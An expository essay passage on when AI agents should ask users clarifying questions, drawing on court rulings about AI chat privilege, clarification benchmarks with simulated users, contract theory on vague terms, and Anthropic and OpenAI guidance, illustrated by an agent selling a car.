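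Rakoff also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted on his own and not for his lawyers. Other courts disagree. On February 10, 2026, the day Rakoff first announced his decision, a federal judge in Michigan protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who was representing herself. The judge reasoned that such programs "are tools, not persons", so using one doesn't amount to showing the material to an opponent (Paul, Weiss, *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*). In June a Texas judge agreed but still made the company in that case disclose which of the lawsuit's documents it had shared with ChatGPT, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed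 and fear that it will discourage people from using AI for legal help.

This disagreement matters only to people preparing for a lawsuit. The hatchback's owner has no such protection for a message saying, "I had a seizure, so I'm selling my car." If the owner had kept driving for a week against the doctor's advice and hit a cyclist, the cyclist's lawyer would want that message as evidence.

A person may disclose information to an AI agent without answering any question. Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb is suing over a trademark, gave an agent access to a folder containing the company's confidential files. He argued that he hadn't uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that a federal magistrate judge rejected this argument on December 2, 2026. The judge held that giving the agent access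 counted as submitting the files to an AI tool, which the court's secrecy order allowed only after Tillman had certified certain safeguards in writing. The ruling covers only one order in one case, but a car owner who lets an agent search their email for service records may also be disclosing a letter from their doctor.

### People who confide anyway

These risks don't seem to stop many people. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports that people often turn to chatbots about health problems and legal worries, and for emotional support. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article about a growing number of Americans whose private conversations with chatbots have become public in court. Heppner wrote about his defense knowing that prosecutors were investigating him.

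Court cases are a biased sample because they include people who typed something damaging but not people who decided against it. They can show that some people confide a great deal, but not how many hold back or what they leave out. People might tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor, because the embarrassment and fear of a lecture that keep patients quiet may be weaker when no human is listening.

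Many users may also assume that their chats are as private as a conversation with a doctor. Like Craswell's misinformed buyers, they would then be basing their decisions on a rule that doesn't exist. If the agent selling the hatchback asks why the car is for sale, the owner may well mention the seizure without hesitation. The answer is true, but "I've stopped driving" would have been enough for the advertisement, and the owner has now created a record of the seizure that no doctor's duty of confidentiality covers.

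## When people do answer an AI system's questions, are the answers usable?

An owner who readily mentions the seizure will probably answer the agent's other questions too, but it is less clear whether the agent should act on those answers. An answer is usable if it is true, stable and specific enough that acting on it serves the owner better than acting on the agent's best guess. If the owner says "about $300" for a sale by Friday but would say $900 tomorrow, the answer is unstable, even though it is honest and specific.

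Researchers have explored having language models interview people about what they want since at least 2023, when Belinda Li and colleagues proposed a version called generative active task elicitation. Since 2025, researchers have run many larger tests and mostly found that asking questions helps. But in most of these tests, a second AI model plays the user and has the answers before the conversation starts.

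### Putting back what the researchers took out

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested AI agents that fix software faults. They started with 500 real reports of problems in Python programs, all of which human reviewers had judged complete enough to work from. The AI model GPT-4o shortened each report to a summary, dropping details such as error messages and snippets of code. GPT-4o also played the user, answering questions only from the full report and replying "I don't have that information" if the report didn't cover a question.

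Six models tried to fix the faults when given the full report, only the summary, or the summary and a chance to question the simulated user. Asking questions improved all six models' performance, by up to 74 percent compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 percent of its own. These gains came when the instructions required the models to ask questions. Without a prompt to ask, they almost never did.

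Asking more questions didn't reliably produce better results. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per report and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but the answers gave them nearly the same amount of information. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a real user probably wouldn't know.

The simulated user also sometimes had information that a real user may lack. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave it the locations of the files that needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60 percent of faults when it obtained a location and 38 percent when it did not. It asked for locations in only 9 percent of cases, so this information had little effect on its overall score, but some of the weaker models asked in about 30 percent.

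Travel planning is closer to the car owner's problem because it involves tastes. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o plays a traveler with a hidden list of preferences about flights, hotels, restaurants and so on. The traveler reveals them indirectly. For example, a traveler who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule. The agent can ask questions and search a database before recommending anything.

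The best of the 11 models, Claude Sonnet 4, uncovered only 26 percent of the preferences by asking. It learned another 8 percent because the simulated traveler volunteers a preference when the conversation stalls. Allowing longer conversations didn't reliably help.

Good recommendations didn't prove that the questions were good, either. When Qian and colleagues let the models recommend several options and counted only the best one, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, but the share of preferences it had uncovered fell from 27 to 15 percent. It evidently did better by covering more possibilities, much as the hatchback's agent could please more owners by sending them five offers without learning anything about them.

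*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to ask better questions. Ordinary training often rewards a chatbot for its next reply, which favors answering immediately. *CollabLLM* instead simulated the next few turns of the conversation and rewarded replies that led to a better result later. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, who had a goal such as producing a particular article, solving a math problem or getting a piece of code to work.

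The trained model did better than the same small Llama model with instructions to ask questions. Its accuracy on hard math problems was 16.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent, and its documents were slightly closer in wording to the target articles. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the best versions improved performance by 18.5 percent. These gains all came from simulations, although Wu and colleagues also tested the model with real people.

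### The answer that always exists

In these tests, the agent gets only part of a complete description of what the user wants. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would still be recovering withheld information.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use reports that were vague to begin with, because those have no complete version to compare against. Without one, it would be hard to tell whether an agent did better because it had filled a real gap or for some other reason. This choice is sensible, but it excludes anyone who wrote a vague report because they hadn't decided what they wanted. The naturally vague reports had more technical details than the shortened ones, and also more unfinished sentences and streams of thought.

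When the simulated user answers "I don't have that information," it means only that the original report didn't mention what was asked. The simulated user has no way to answer "I haven't decided" or "I'd have to see it first."

Qian and colleagues say that people often make requests before they have fully worked out their goals, but their simulated traveler has a complete list of preferences from the start and reveals it in stages. The test doesn't include a traveler who has never considered how much extra to pay for a direct flight.

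Suppose researchers test the hatchback's agent on 100 simulated owners. They give half of the owners a note that they would give up $300 to sell by Friday, and the other half a note that they would give up $900. As before, waiting a month would bring in $600 more, so only the second group should sell now. An agent that asks gets all 100 right, compared with 50 for one that never asks and always waits.

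The result changes if the simulated owners are replaced with 100 real owners who have no settled view and are equally likely to say $300 or $900 on any given day. The agent asks on Monday and does as they say. If they were asked again on Tuesday, only about 50 would agree with what the agent did, the same number as if it had never asked. In a less extreme case, where 80 of the 100 would repeat their answer, asking would be well worth it, but the gain would be 30 owners, compared with 50 in the simulated test.

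Some methods for training models to ask questions, and for choosing which questions to ask, make the same assumption. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a question if the user's reply makes a known correct answer more likely. This addresses a weakness in models they had only prompted to ask, which either asked every time or asked questions too vague to help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly values a question by how far the reply shifts the agent's beliefs toward the user's "ground-truth goal".

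Neither measure works when the owner has no true figure, because the reply then has nothing to move the agent toward. *BED-LLM* (2025) nevertheless applies a similar approach to film taste, using 200 simulated users who each have a fixed paragraph describing what they like. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a mathematical model of the same problem, treats the effort of answering as a burden on the user but assumes that users can state their preference on every feature.

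For software faults, the assumption is often reasonable. The text of an error message that somebody saw yesterday doesn't depend on how the agent asks about it. *Asking What Matters* (2026), another study of software agents, looks at which missing details affect the result most and which questions users can answer. A question that passes both tests works well for recovering a fact. A question about the car owner's $300 would seem to pass them too, since the choice to wait depends on the figure and the owner can easily name one.

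Even when a settled answer exists, simulated users may supply it too willingly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users said things like "please" and "thank you" in 39 percent of their turns, about twice as often as real users.

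Knowing too much is a bigger problem for simulated users than politeness, which is fairly harmless. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people and that simulated pupils suffer from a "curse of knowledge". A model given the owner's note with the figure "$300" will have difficulty simulating an owner who doesn't know that figure.

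### Simulated users who can't answer yet

Two studies from 2026 drop part of the assumption. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose wishes become more specific during the conversation. The user might first ask for a story with an animal in it, realize from a draft about a dog that the animal should be a pet, and settle on a cat when the assistant offers one. Until then, the simulated user can't answer the question "What type of pet?"

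An AI model created these wishes by breaking down existing stories, articles and drawings into specific requirements and then making those requirements progressively vaguer. The simulated user starts with the vague versions and can mention a specific one only after the assistant has raised it or produced something that satisfies it. Near misses also help, because a user who sees several wrong animals can gradually arrive at the right one.

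This made ordinary clarifying questions less useful. Kim and colleagues told two small models to help users work out what they wanted. The Llama model mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score for uncovering wishes in the drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0. The Qwen model offered concrete options instead, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. The questioning model from Wu and colleagues did slightly worse than an untrained Llama on all three tasks.

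Training on the new simulated users raised Llama's creative writing score from 38.2 to 42.4 but did not change its best score in technical writing. Kim and colleagues think the trained model varied the structure of articles too much instead of following the usual conventions.

However, each simulated user has a hidden story or drawing to get back to. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery, in which the assistant helps users notice what they were already inclined to want. They don't model users who start with no inclination and form their wishes from what the assistant happens to mention. Their model fits the homeowner's recognition of the seventh tile quite well, but not the price she put on two weeks without a kitchen, which the builder's remark about another client helped create.

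In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) made a similar change to a simulation of online shopping. They borrow a distinction from economics between features shoppers can judge right away (such as size), features they can judge only after seeing examples, and features they need explained. Someone who has never heard of lyocell can't say whether they prefer it to viscose. In the simulation, shoppers answer questions only about the first kind of feature. The agent has to show examples or give an explanation to get answers about the others.

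The simulated shoppers are based on real purchase and rating records for clothes, films and books. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the item that the real person bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 percent of the time when it had every preference at the start, but only 28 percent of the time when it had to draw them out over up to five turns.

That fall combines two difficulties: the agent has to ask for preferences, and users can't yet state some of them. A comparison using GPT-5.2 isolates the second. The model succeeded 57.0 percent of the time when simulated shoppers could answer any question, but 27.7 percent when they needed examples or explanations to state some preferences. Testing only with shoppers who could answer everything would therefore have roughly doubled its apparent success rate.

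The size of that gap depends on how Saracay and colleagues sorted the preferences. They used purchase records, which gave some odd results. For clothes, 60 of the 100 simulated shoppers needed examples before they could say anything about price, and another 26 needed an explanation, though most people looking for a sweater could presumably name a budget. The simulation probably exaggerates how little shoppers know about some features, even if the general problem is real.

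The agents also missed many chances to inform shoppers or learn what they wanted. All five models typically left technical features unexplained. When they showed examples, they often described only the features the shopper had already mentioned. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had clearly stated. When Saracay and colleagues replaced one model's descriptions with full lists of each item's features, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

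### What real people said

Saracay and colleagues also asked 25 real people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, people could type a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People then stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after getting an explanation.

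These are some of the most direct figures on what happens when an AI system's user can admit to having no answer. They come from a small group of mostly young people whom the researchers recruited by word of mouth. The researchers counted any preference a person typed afterwards as a success. Nobody bought a sweater, and the researchers didn't ask again the next day to see whether the answer had changed. Examples clearly helped people say something, but the study can't show how often they would keep the preference they gave.

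A form with only a text box would probably have got more answers at the first attempt, but some would have been no more settled than the homeowner's "pantry". "I don't care" is also a useful option because it leaves the agent free to choose, whereas an invented preference rules out sweaters the person would have been happy with.

Kim and colleagues tested their trained model on 75 people who were writing stories, poems or personal essays. They randomly assigned each person to the trained model, an ordinary model, or an ordinary model instructed to help people work out what they wanted. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 84 percent of people using the trained model, 80 percent using the ordinary one, and 72 percent using the ordinary one with instructions. If the groups were the same size, one more person gave a rating that high with the trained model than with the ordinary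 one.

One user of the instructed model said its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", though others felt the model wasted time before starting. Some users thought the new model knew what they wanted before they did. It may have helped them discover an existing preference, or they may have liked its first suggestion and adopted it.

Among the 75, Kim and colleagues found only four conversations in which someone really changed their mind, such as by asking for fantasy and then for something realistic, or for free verse and then for rhyme. They checked by hand only the possible reversals that an AI model flagged, so they may have missed some. The task also took about 15 minutes on average, so the study couldn't capture later changes, like that of the owner who says $300 today and $900 tomorrow.

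Changes in what people type don't always mean that what they want has changed, either. *Promptile* (2026) examined 1,445 past prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that people often adjusted their instructions after seeing the result. One said they would reword a prompt even if they believed it already described what they wanted. If the owner first writes "sell it fast" and later "don't go too low", they may have changed their mind or may only be correcting an agent that took "fast" too literally.

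It is harder to say how much an AI system's suggestions shape the answers, because none of these studies offered different options to similar people and compared what they said they wanted, as Ariely and colleagues did with the starting prices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests that people who rate chatbots' answers for training may also construct some preferences on the spot. The same could happen when a user picks from a chatbot's three suggestions, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the suggestions.

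People don't necessarily prefer the kind of question that would help them most. *When and How to Ask* (2026) asked participants to choose how a recommendation system should continue various conversations. They mostly preferred questions about general features early on and reacting to particular items later. This result and the finding that people without a settled preference need examples can both be true. Participants were choosing which question they liked, and the study doesn't establish which kind would have produced answers they later stood by. Someone can also know that they want a comedy and still need to see some titles before choosing one.

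### How many questions people will put up with

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with an AI assistant. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and took 10.4 percent less time than those who used an ordinary model. One person praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of", so a question can sometimes get people thinking even if they have no answer ready.

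In the same study, another group used an ordinary model that had been told to ask questions, and a participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". People took 15.6 percent less time with the trained model than with the ordinary one, but even the trained model made someone repeat information they had already given. Participants had answered a few questions about their topic before they began, which may have made their aims clearer than those of an ordinary user.

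*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) provides some evidence on much longer sessions. Eleven of 30 interviews with the AI agent ended early, and patients stopped two of them after more than an hour because they were taking too long. A dementia interview is very different from a few questions about a car, and these studies give clearer evidence that people get annoyed and give up than that their answers get worse. People who are tired of questions but keep going may be harder to spot, because they still answer every time.

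### Checking less after answering

Asking only a couple of questions causes much less trouble, but it can change what people do afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each faced three everyday decisions from a set of six that included buying a car and renting an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half went straight to the assistant's recommendation. Each question had two options, each with a benefit and a drawback.

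The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three each person saw broke one of the stated requirements. For example, someone who needed a new door lock within a week might choose to install it themselves. The assistant would then recommend a lock that they could install but that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
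| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Asked for a change to suit their own preferences | 19% | 11% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

The assistant's questions made people more likely to accept both good and bad recommendations. Among those who had answered questions, 60 percent accepted a flawed recommendation when the flaw concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 percent when it concerned something else. They may have felt that the part they had discussed was settled, or they may have seen their own choice reflected there and stopped reading. Zheng and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

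The paper attributes the fall in requests for changes to the assistant having already learned what people wanted. That is probably part of the reason, because the assistant had chosen at random for people who hadn't answered questions. But people who had answered also spent less time reading, so they had less chance to notice that they disliked what they had asked for. The questions offered no "not sure" option, and nobody checked later whether people still agreed with their choices. The fall in requests is therefore weak evidence that the answers were usable.

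These participants were all real people making hypothetical decisions. Someone spending $15,000 of their own money on a car would presumably read more carefully than someone earning £3 for a survey.

### Speed or price?

Suppose the agent selling the hatchback asks its owner, "Would you rather sell quickly or get the best price?" The owner needs cash and says "quickly". That answer may well be true and fairly stable, since people's rankings seem to change less than the prices they name. But it isn't specific enough to tell the agent whether to give up $200 or $1,000 for a quick sale.

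The agent could ask for a figure instead. In a typical simulated test, that would be the better question because it recovers the number in the simulated owner's file. The real owner has no such file, and if they reply "$300", the agent can't tell whether they have thought about it.

The agent might get a more considered answer by describing a buyer who will pay $7,100 on Friday and adding that similar cars fetch about $7,700 after a month. The sweater study suggests that most people can respond to something concrete like this. If the owner takes the Friday offer, the agent learns that, on that day and given those two choices, they would give up about $600 to sell sooner. None of the studies shows whether the owner would make the same choice the next morning.

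Getting an answer also creates a risk. Suppose the owner has told the agent not to accept less than $7,000 and then says that speed matters more than price. The agent finds a buyer who can collect the car on Friday but offers only $6,900, and it sends the offer to the owner for approval. If Zheng and colleagues' result carries over to real sales, the owner is more likely to approve the offer because the agent asked about speed first.

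## What can be done when forcing an answer will not work?

Suppose the agent asks the hatchback's owner for the lowest price they would accept, and the owner leaves the box blank. The owner may be withholding a figure, or may never have worked one out. If the agent insists on a number, it will probably get one, but a secretive owner will type a false figure and an undecided owner will make one up. The agent first needs to find out why the owner left the box blank.

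### Telling "won't say" from "can't say"

An owner who is hiding a figure should be more willing to reveal it on better terms. The agent could promise to keep the figure out of its messages to buyers, or a dealer could commit to a price before asking for the owner's limit. Neither promise helps an owner who hasn't decided on a figure. That owner may do better with two concrete offers to compare. If the agent asks again a few days later and gets a different answer, the first one probably wasn't settled.

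Suppose 100 owners leave the box blank, 60 because they are hiding a figure and 40 because they don't have one. After the agent promises confidentiality, 45 of the first group and 10 of the second enter a figure, those 10 mostly out of politeness. About 82 percent of the figures come from owners who already had one. Of the 45 owners who still leave the box blank, 30 are undecided, so the agent should now try examples instead of repeating its promise.

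All three tests can mislead. "I haven't decided" is a polite way to refuse, and an example can give someone a preference they didn't have before. An owner who has typed a false limit of $7,400 will probably type it again next week, so a stable answer isn't necessarily a true one. A changed answer may only mean that the owner has since learned the car needs new brakes. An agent also can't honestly promise confidentiality if its provider keeps the chats and a court could ask for them.

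Researchers have tried the confidentiality test mainly on young patients, the examples test on the 25 sweater shoppers, and the repeated-questions test mainly on seriously ill patients. The results suggest that each test detects a real effect, but they don't show how accurately the three together would sort a single group of silent people.

### Enforcing a deal with a gap in it

Businesses often sign contracts with a gap that both sides know about. *More is Less* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, 2023) proposes one reason, which is that every term in a contract becomes a reference point in later arguments. Suppose a café's contract with a bakery sets $500 for an extra delivery on festival days. When the café needs an extra delivery for a wedding, the bakery may hold out for $500 even though the order is half the size. An owner who says "$300 to sell by Friday" runs a similar risk, because the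 agent may apply that figure in a week when the owner no longer needs the cash.

Lawyers also leave terms vague to protect secrets. In *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, Thomas (2023) advises drafters to choose the vague term if it gives a material strategic advantage, or if the precise one would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. This advice would suit the stove company with its launch date, or the athlete who wants more insurance.

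If parties sign a contract without agreeing on a term, leaving it "to be agreed upon", and later dispute it, courts usually either fill the gap or refuse to enforce the deal. *'Agreeing to Disagree'* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) proposes instead that either side could enforce the deal, but only on the reasonable terms most favorable to the other side.

In his example, a landlord and tenant agree on everything except the rent, and reasonable rents for such a property range from $3,000 to $5,000 a month.

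| How the court fills the gap | Monthly rent |
|---|---|
| With a reasonable term | About $4,000 |
| With a penalty default against a landlord who drafted the lease | $3,000 |
| Ben-Shahar's rule, if the tenant enforces the lease | $5,000 |
| Ben-Shahar's rule, if the landlord enforces the lease | $3,000 |

Neither side has to reveal its limit. A tenant who would pay at most $4,600 declines the lease, and one who would pay $5,200 can insist on getting it for $5,000. The landlord has little reason to complain, since $5,000 is the most he could reasonably have hoped for. Ben-Shahar argues that this gives both sides enough security to start investing before they have agreed on everything. A tenant can pay for a shop's new layout knowing that the landlord can't simply walk away. If her work raises the going rent to $5,500, the landlord still gets only $5,000, because his best terms exclude any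 value she created.

A California court did something similar in 1961, in *Ontario Downs Co. v. Lauppe*. The seller had agreed to sell 16 acres of a 450-acre property for $50,000, without settling which 16, and then backed out. The court let the deal stand and left the choice of parcel to the parties. If the buyer would accept any parcel, the seller had to choose an appropriate one, and if the seller refused, the buyer could choose. The threat of losing the choice penalizes silence, but it falls on someone who can answer, since landowners generally know which part of their land they would miss least.

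One objection is that people will exploit the rule. A landlord who would accept $4,000 might pretend to walk away, hoping that the tenant will enforce the lease at $5,000. Ben-Shahar replies that the tenant will suspect a bluff, and that a landlord who makes the threat convincing may end up with no tenant. People already bluff like this when a court would enforce nothing, so he doubts that his rule makes the problem worse.

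Ben-Shahar's reply deals with the bluffing fairly well, but a court still has to work out which terms are best for the other side. A landlord may care more about who the tenant is than about the last $500, and a judge can't easily put a price on that. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that courts seldom use the approach, and that they sometimes don't use it even when it would be easy.

### Working out the product together

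Drug companies often have to sign a contract before anyone knows what they are buying. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) describes contracts that set up a process for arriving at a specification instead of stating one. The parties agree on who will meet, what each must show the other, and who decides at each stage.

In 1999 the large drug company Warner-Lambert and the much smaller Ligand Pharmaceuticals agreed to look for drugs that act through the body's estrogen receptors. A marketable drug was probably more than a decade away. Ligand would do the early research during a 15-month exploratory phase, mostly with Warner-Lambert's money. The project would then end unless Warner-Lambert gave written notice to continue for another three years. A committee with three members from each company directed the research, and its decisions had to be unanimous. If the members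 couldn't agree, the dispute went to Ligand's chief executive and the head of Warner-Lambert's research division.

Warner-Lambert therefore had to decide only whether the latest results justified the next phase, and did not have to say in 1999 which drug it wanted. If it said nothing, the project ended.

Under this arrangement, once Ligand had found a promising compound, Warner-Lambert could pretend to be disappointed and demand a lower royalty. Ligand would have had trouble proving the pretense, so the contract made proof largely unnecessary. If Warner-Lambert dropped a compound, Ligand could usually develop it with somebody else. If Warner-Lambert left the project, it had to stay out of the field for a time. It also owed royalties if it soon took one of the joint compounds toward human trials by itself.

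Gilson and colleagues think that working together also discourages cheating during the research. Each company spends months learning what the other can do and how it handles disagreements, and would have to start again with a new partner. If cheating would gain a company $2 million but replacing its partner would cost $3 million, the company is better off not cheating.

That protection can fail. Gilson and colleagues cite a 2006 case in which Eli Lilly had set up a secret team that used jointly produced information for its own purposes, and the court held that its partner, Emisphere, could end the contract. They also stress that they chose their three main contracts to illustrate a theory and don't yet know how far it applies to other contracts.

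### Vague on purpose

When one company agrees to buy another, months can pass before the sale closes. The contract normally lets the buyer back out if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before then, but barely defines the term. A 20 percent fall in revenue would be an easy test to write but an unreliable one, because revenue can fall that much when one large order slips into the next quarter, and can hold steady while the business loses its best customers.

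Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, argue that the vague version can work better because it is expensive to argue about. Suppose the buyer backs out and the seller must decide whether to sue for $10 million. The seller knows how the business is really doing, and a court will usually get it right. These figures are illustrative:

| | Business is sound | Business has declined |
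|---|---|---|
| Seller's chance of winning | 80% | 20% |
| Expected award | $8 million | $2 million |
| After legal costs of $3 million | $5 million gain | $1 million loss |

The seller sues only if the business is sound, so the decision to sue gives the buyer information that the seller's assurances couldn't. A buyer who expects this has less reason to abandon a sound deal. If lawsuits were free, every seller would sue, and if they cost $9 million, none would. The parties can fix the damages in advance, or choose a cheaper or more expensive way to settle disputes, so that only sellers of sound businesses sue.

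Vague terms also invite each side to read them in its own favor, which is why commentators called for precise thresholds after the 2008 financial crisis, when many large takeovers collapsed. In a takeover worth billions, even an expensive lawsuit may cost too little to deter a seller with a weak case. For example, the drugmaker Akorn sued when Fresenius Kabi backed out of buying it, but in 2018 a Delaware court found a material adverse change and let Fresenius go. Choi and Triantis show that vagueness can help, but they don't compare it with other ways of solving the same problems.

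This method is the hardest to apply to an AI agent, because someone selling a hatchback won't sue over a vague instruction. But a seller who can't define "a fair price" in advance may still recognize one when a buyer offers it.

### What an agent can do instead

An agent can write a draft for the person to correct. When Apple sold a factory to the manufacturer SCI in 1996, it promised to buy a share of its computers and circuit boards from SCI for three years, though neither company knew what those products would be. According to Gilson and colleagues, Apple was to write the first product plan within a month, probably based on its existing designs, and the two companies would prepare later plans together. If Apple wanted a change, SCI had a week to report what it would cost, and Apple then decided whether to go ahead. Similarly, the agent selling the hatchback can write an advertisement and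 let the owner cross things out.

The sweater study and the trial with 75 writers give some support for using drafts and examples, but a first draft can also act as an anchor. The agent can reduce that risk by offering two quite different drafts, such as one for selling quickly and one for holding out for the full price.

Small, reversible steps let the agent make progress without an answer. It can list the car at $7,900 for a week and see who writes. If nobody does, it can drop the price to $7,700. It shouldn't start at $7,300 and plan to go up, because buyers who have seen the lower price won't forget it. The agent can experiment freely with the advertisement, which is easy to change, but it should check with the owner before completing a sale, because a sale is hard to undo.

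The agent can also fill a gap with a provisional assumption and tell the owner: "I'm assuming you can wait two weeks. Tell me if that's wrong." This works like a court's default rule, except that the owner sees the assumption in time to object. An owner who doesn't reply may not have agreed, or even read the message, so the agent should repeat the assumption when it matters, for example next to an offer that makes sense only for someone in a hurry.

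Some gaps don't matter because every plausible answer leads to the same decision. If a buyer offers $8,000 in cash for collection on Friday, that suits both an owner who wants speed and one who wants the best price. Ben-Shahar's test for an enforceable term, whether the person could reasonably reject it, also works well here. The test can fail in both settings because the person may have an undisclosed reason to refuse, for example if the buyer is the owner's ex-husband.

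Many questions are easier to answer later. An owner who can't say on Monday what a quick sale is worth may have no trouble on Wednesday, when there is a real offer to accept or refuse. But the owner loses the chance to accept if the offer expires before they see the message.

Finally, the owner can set limits without explaining them. "Don't discuss why I'm selling" keeps the owner's medical history private, even from the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, describes an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the weather. Claude is meant to comply, as a new employee would, because there is plausibly a legitimate business reason even if nobody states it. The example concerns businesses that build products on Claude, which get slightly more latitude than ordinary users. But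 Claude is also meant to be less wary of instructions that make it more cautious than of instructions that loosen its defaults, and to respect users' decisions about their own lives.

A limit given without a reason is harder to apply to a case its author didn't foresee. If a car's owner has a hospital appointment but tells the agent only "no viewings on Thursday", the agent can't tell whether a buyer could still inspect the car on the street that day without ringing the bell. It can ask "Does that include viewings from the street?", and the owner can answer without mentioning the hospital.

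### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about asking

Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too free. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. Askell and colleagues say that Claude should ask for clarification when there is "genuine ambiguity", but that asking unnecessary questions on simple tasks makes it annoying and less useful.

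Covering both possibilities is sometimes better than asking. Suppose a business tells Claude to reply only in formal English, and a user writes in French. The business may have wanted formality and forgotten about French speakers, or it may have wanted replies in English. If nothing else settles the matter, Claude might reply formally in both languages, which is sensible when the business isn't there to answer.

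OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), treats misunderstanding mainly as a safety risk. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An earlier version, from February 2025, has a guideline that models should state their assumptions as well as ask, according to the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users and developers can override this default.

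Both policies leave the decision to the model's judgment. Anthropic's wording focuses on whether the request is unclear, and OpenAI's on what would happen if the model guessed wrong. OpenAI's question is more useful in the desktop case, because an assistant that has misread the request may think it is clear, but should still hesitate before deleting files.

A user may not have an answer even when the request is unclear or the action is dangerous. "Sell my car" is ambiguous about how low a price to accept for a quick sale, and a wrong guess could cost hundreds of dollars. Both are good reasons to want the owner's view, but the owner hasn't formed one yet.

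### When is a question worth asking?

A simple rule can take that into account. The figures here are an illustration. Suppose a usable answer would save the owner $200 compared with the agent's best guess. Following an unusable answer would cost $100, and asking costs $10 in time and attention. If *p* is the chance that the answer is usable, the owner's expected gain from the question is

$200 × *p* − $100 × (1 − *p*) − $10

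This is positive only if *p* is more than about 37 percent. If bad answers did no harm, the $100 would disappear and the question would be worth asking whenever *p* exceeded 5 percent. More generally, with a gain *G* from a usable answer, a loss *L* from an unusable one and a cost *a* of asking, the agent should ask if

*p* > (*a* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

If designers test an agent only on simulated users that have the right answer stored, the agent has little chance to learn about *L*. It may then behave as if the threshold were 5 percent and ask far too often.

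The rule also shows why a blank can be better than an answer. If the owner says "I don't know", the question wastes $10, but if the owner invents a figure and the agent follows it, the loss is $110. Suppose 40 of 100 owners have a usable answer and 60 don't. If the agent insists on a figure from everyone, the owners gain $1,000 in total. If it adds a "not sure" button and 30 of the 60 press it, the total rises to $4,000 because each of those 30 loses $10 instead of $110.

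A follow-up question can also help. Suppose asking again the next day costs another $5, reveals 60 percent of the unusable answers and never makes a good one look unusable. The threshold then falls from 37 to about 23 percent. The second question is worth asking unless the agent is more than about 92 percent sure that the first answer was usable.

Estimating *p* is the hard part. The value should be high for facts the owner can look up and lower for prices they have never considered. Even after examples, it is probably below 85 percent, the rate at which the sweater shoppers could state a preference, since some of them might have changed their minds by the next morning.

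### Selling the hatchback

The agent should first ask whether a lender has a claim on the car, because the owner almost certainly knows and an unpaid loan could ruin the sale. Even with the modest stakes in the illustration, a 95 percent chance of a usable answer makes the question worth $175.

The agent shouldn't ask why the car is for sale. The advertisement doesn't need the reason, and the answer would leave a record of the seizure. If a buyer asks, the agent can say that the owner prefers not to discuss it, but shouldn't make up a reason.

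The agent can also work without the owner's lowest price. It lists the car at $7,900, forwards every serious offer to the owner and accepts none without approval. The owner has to read a few more messages, but the agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't have.

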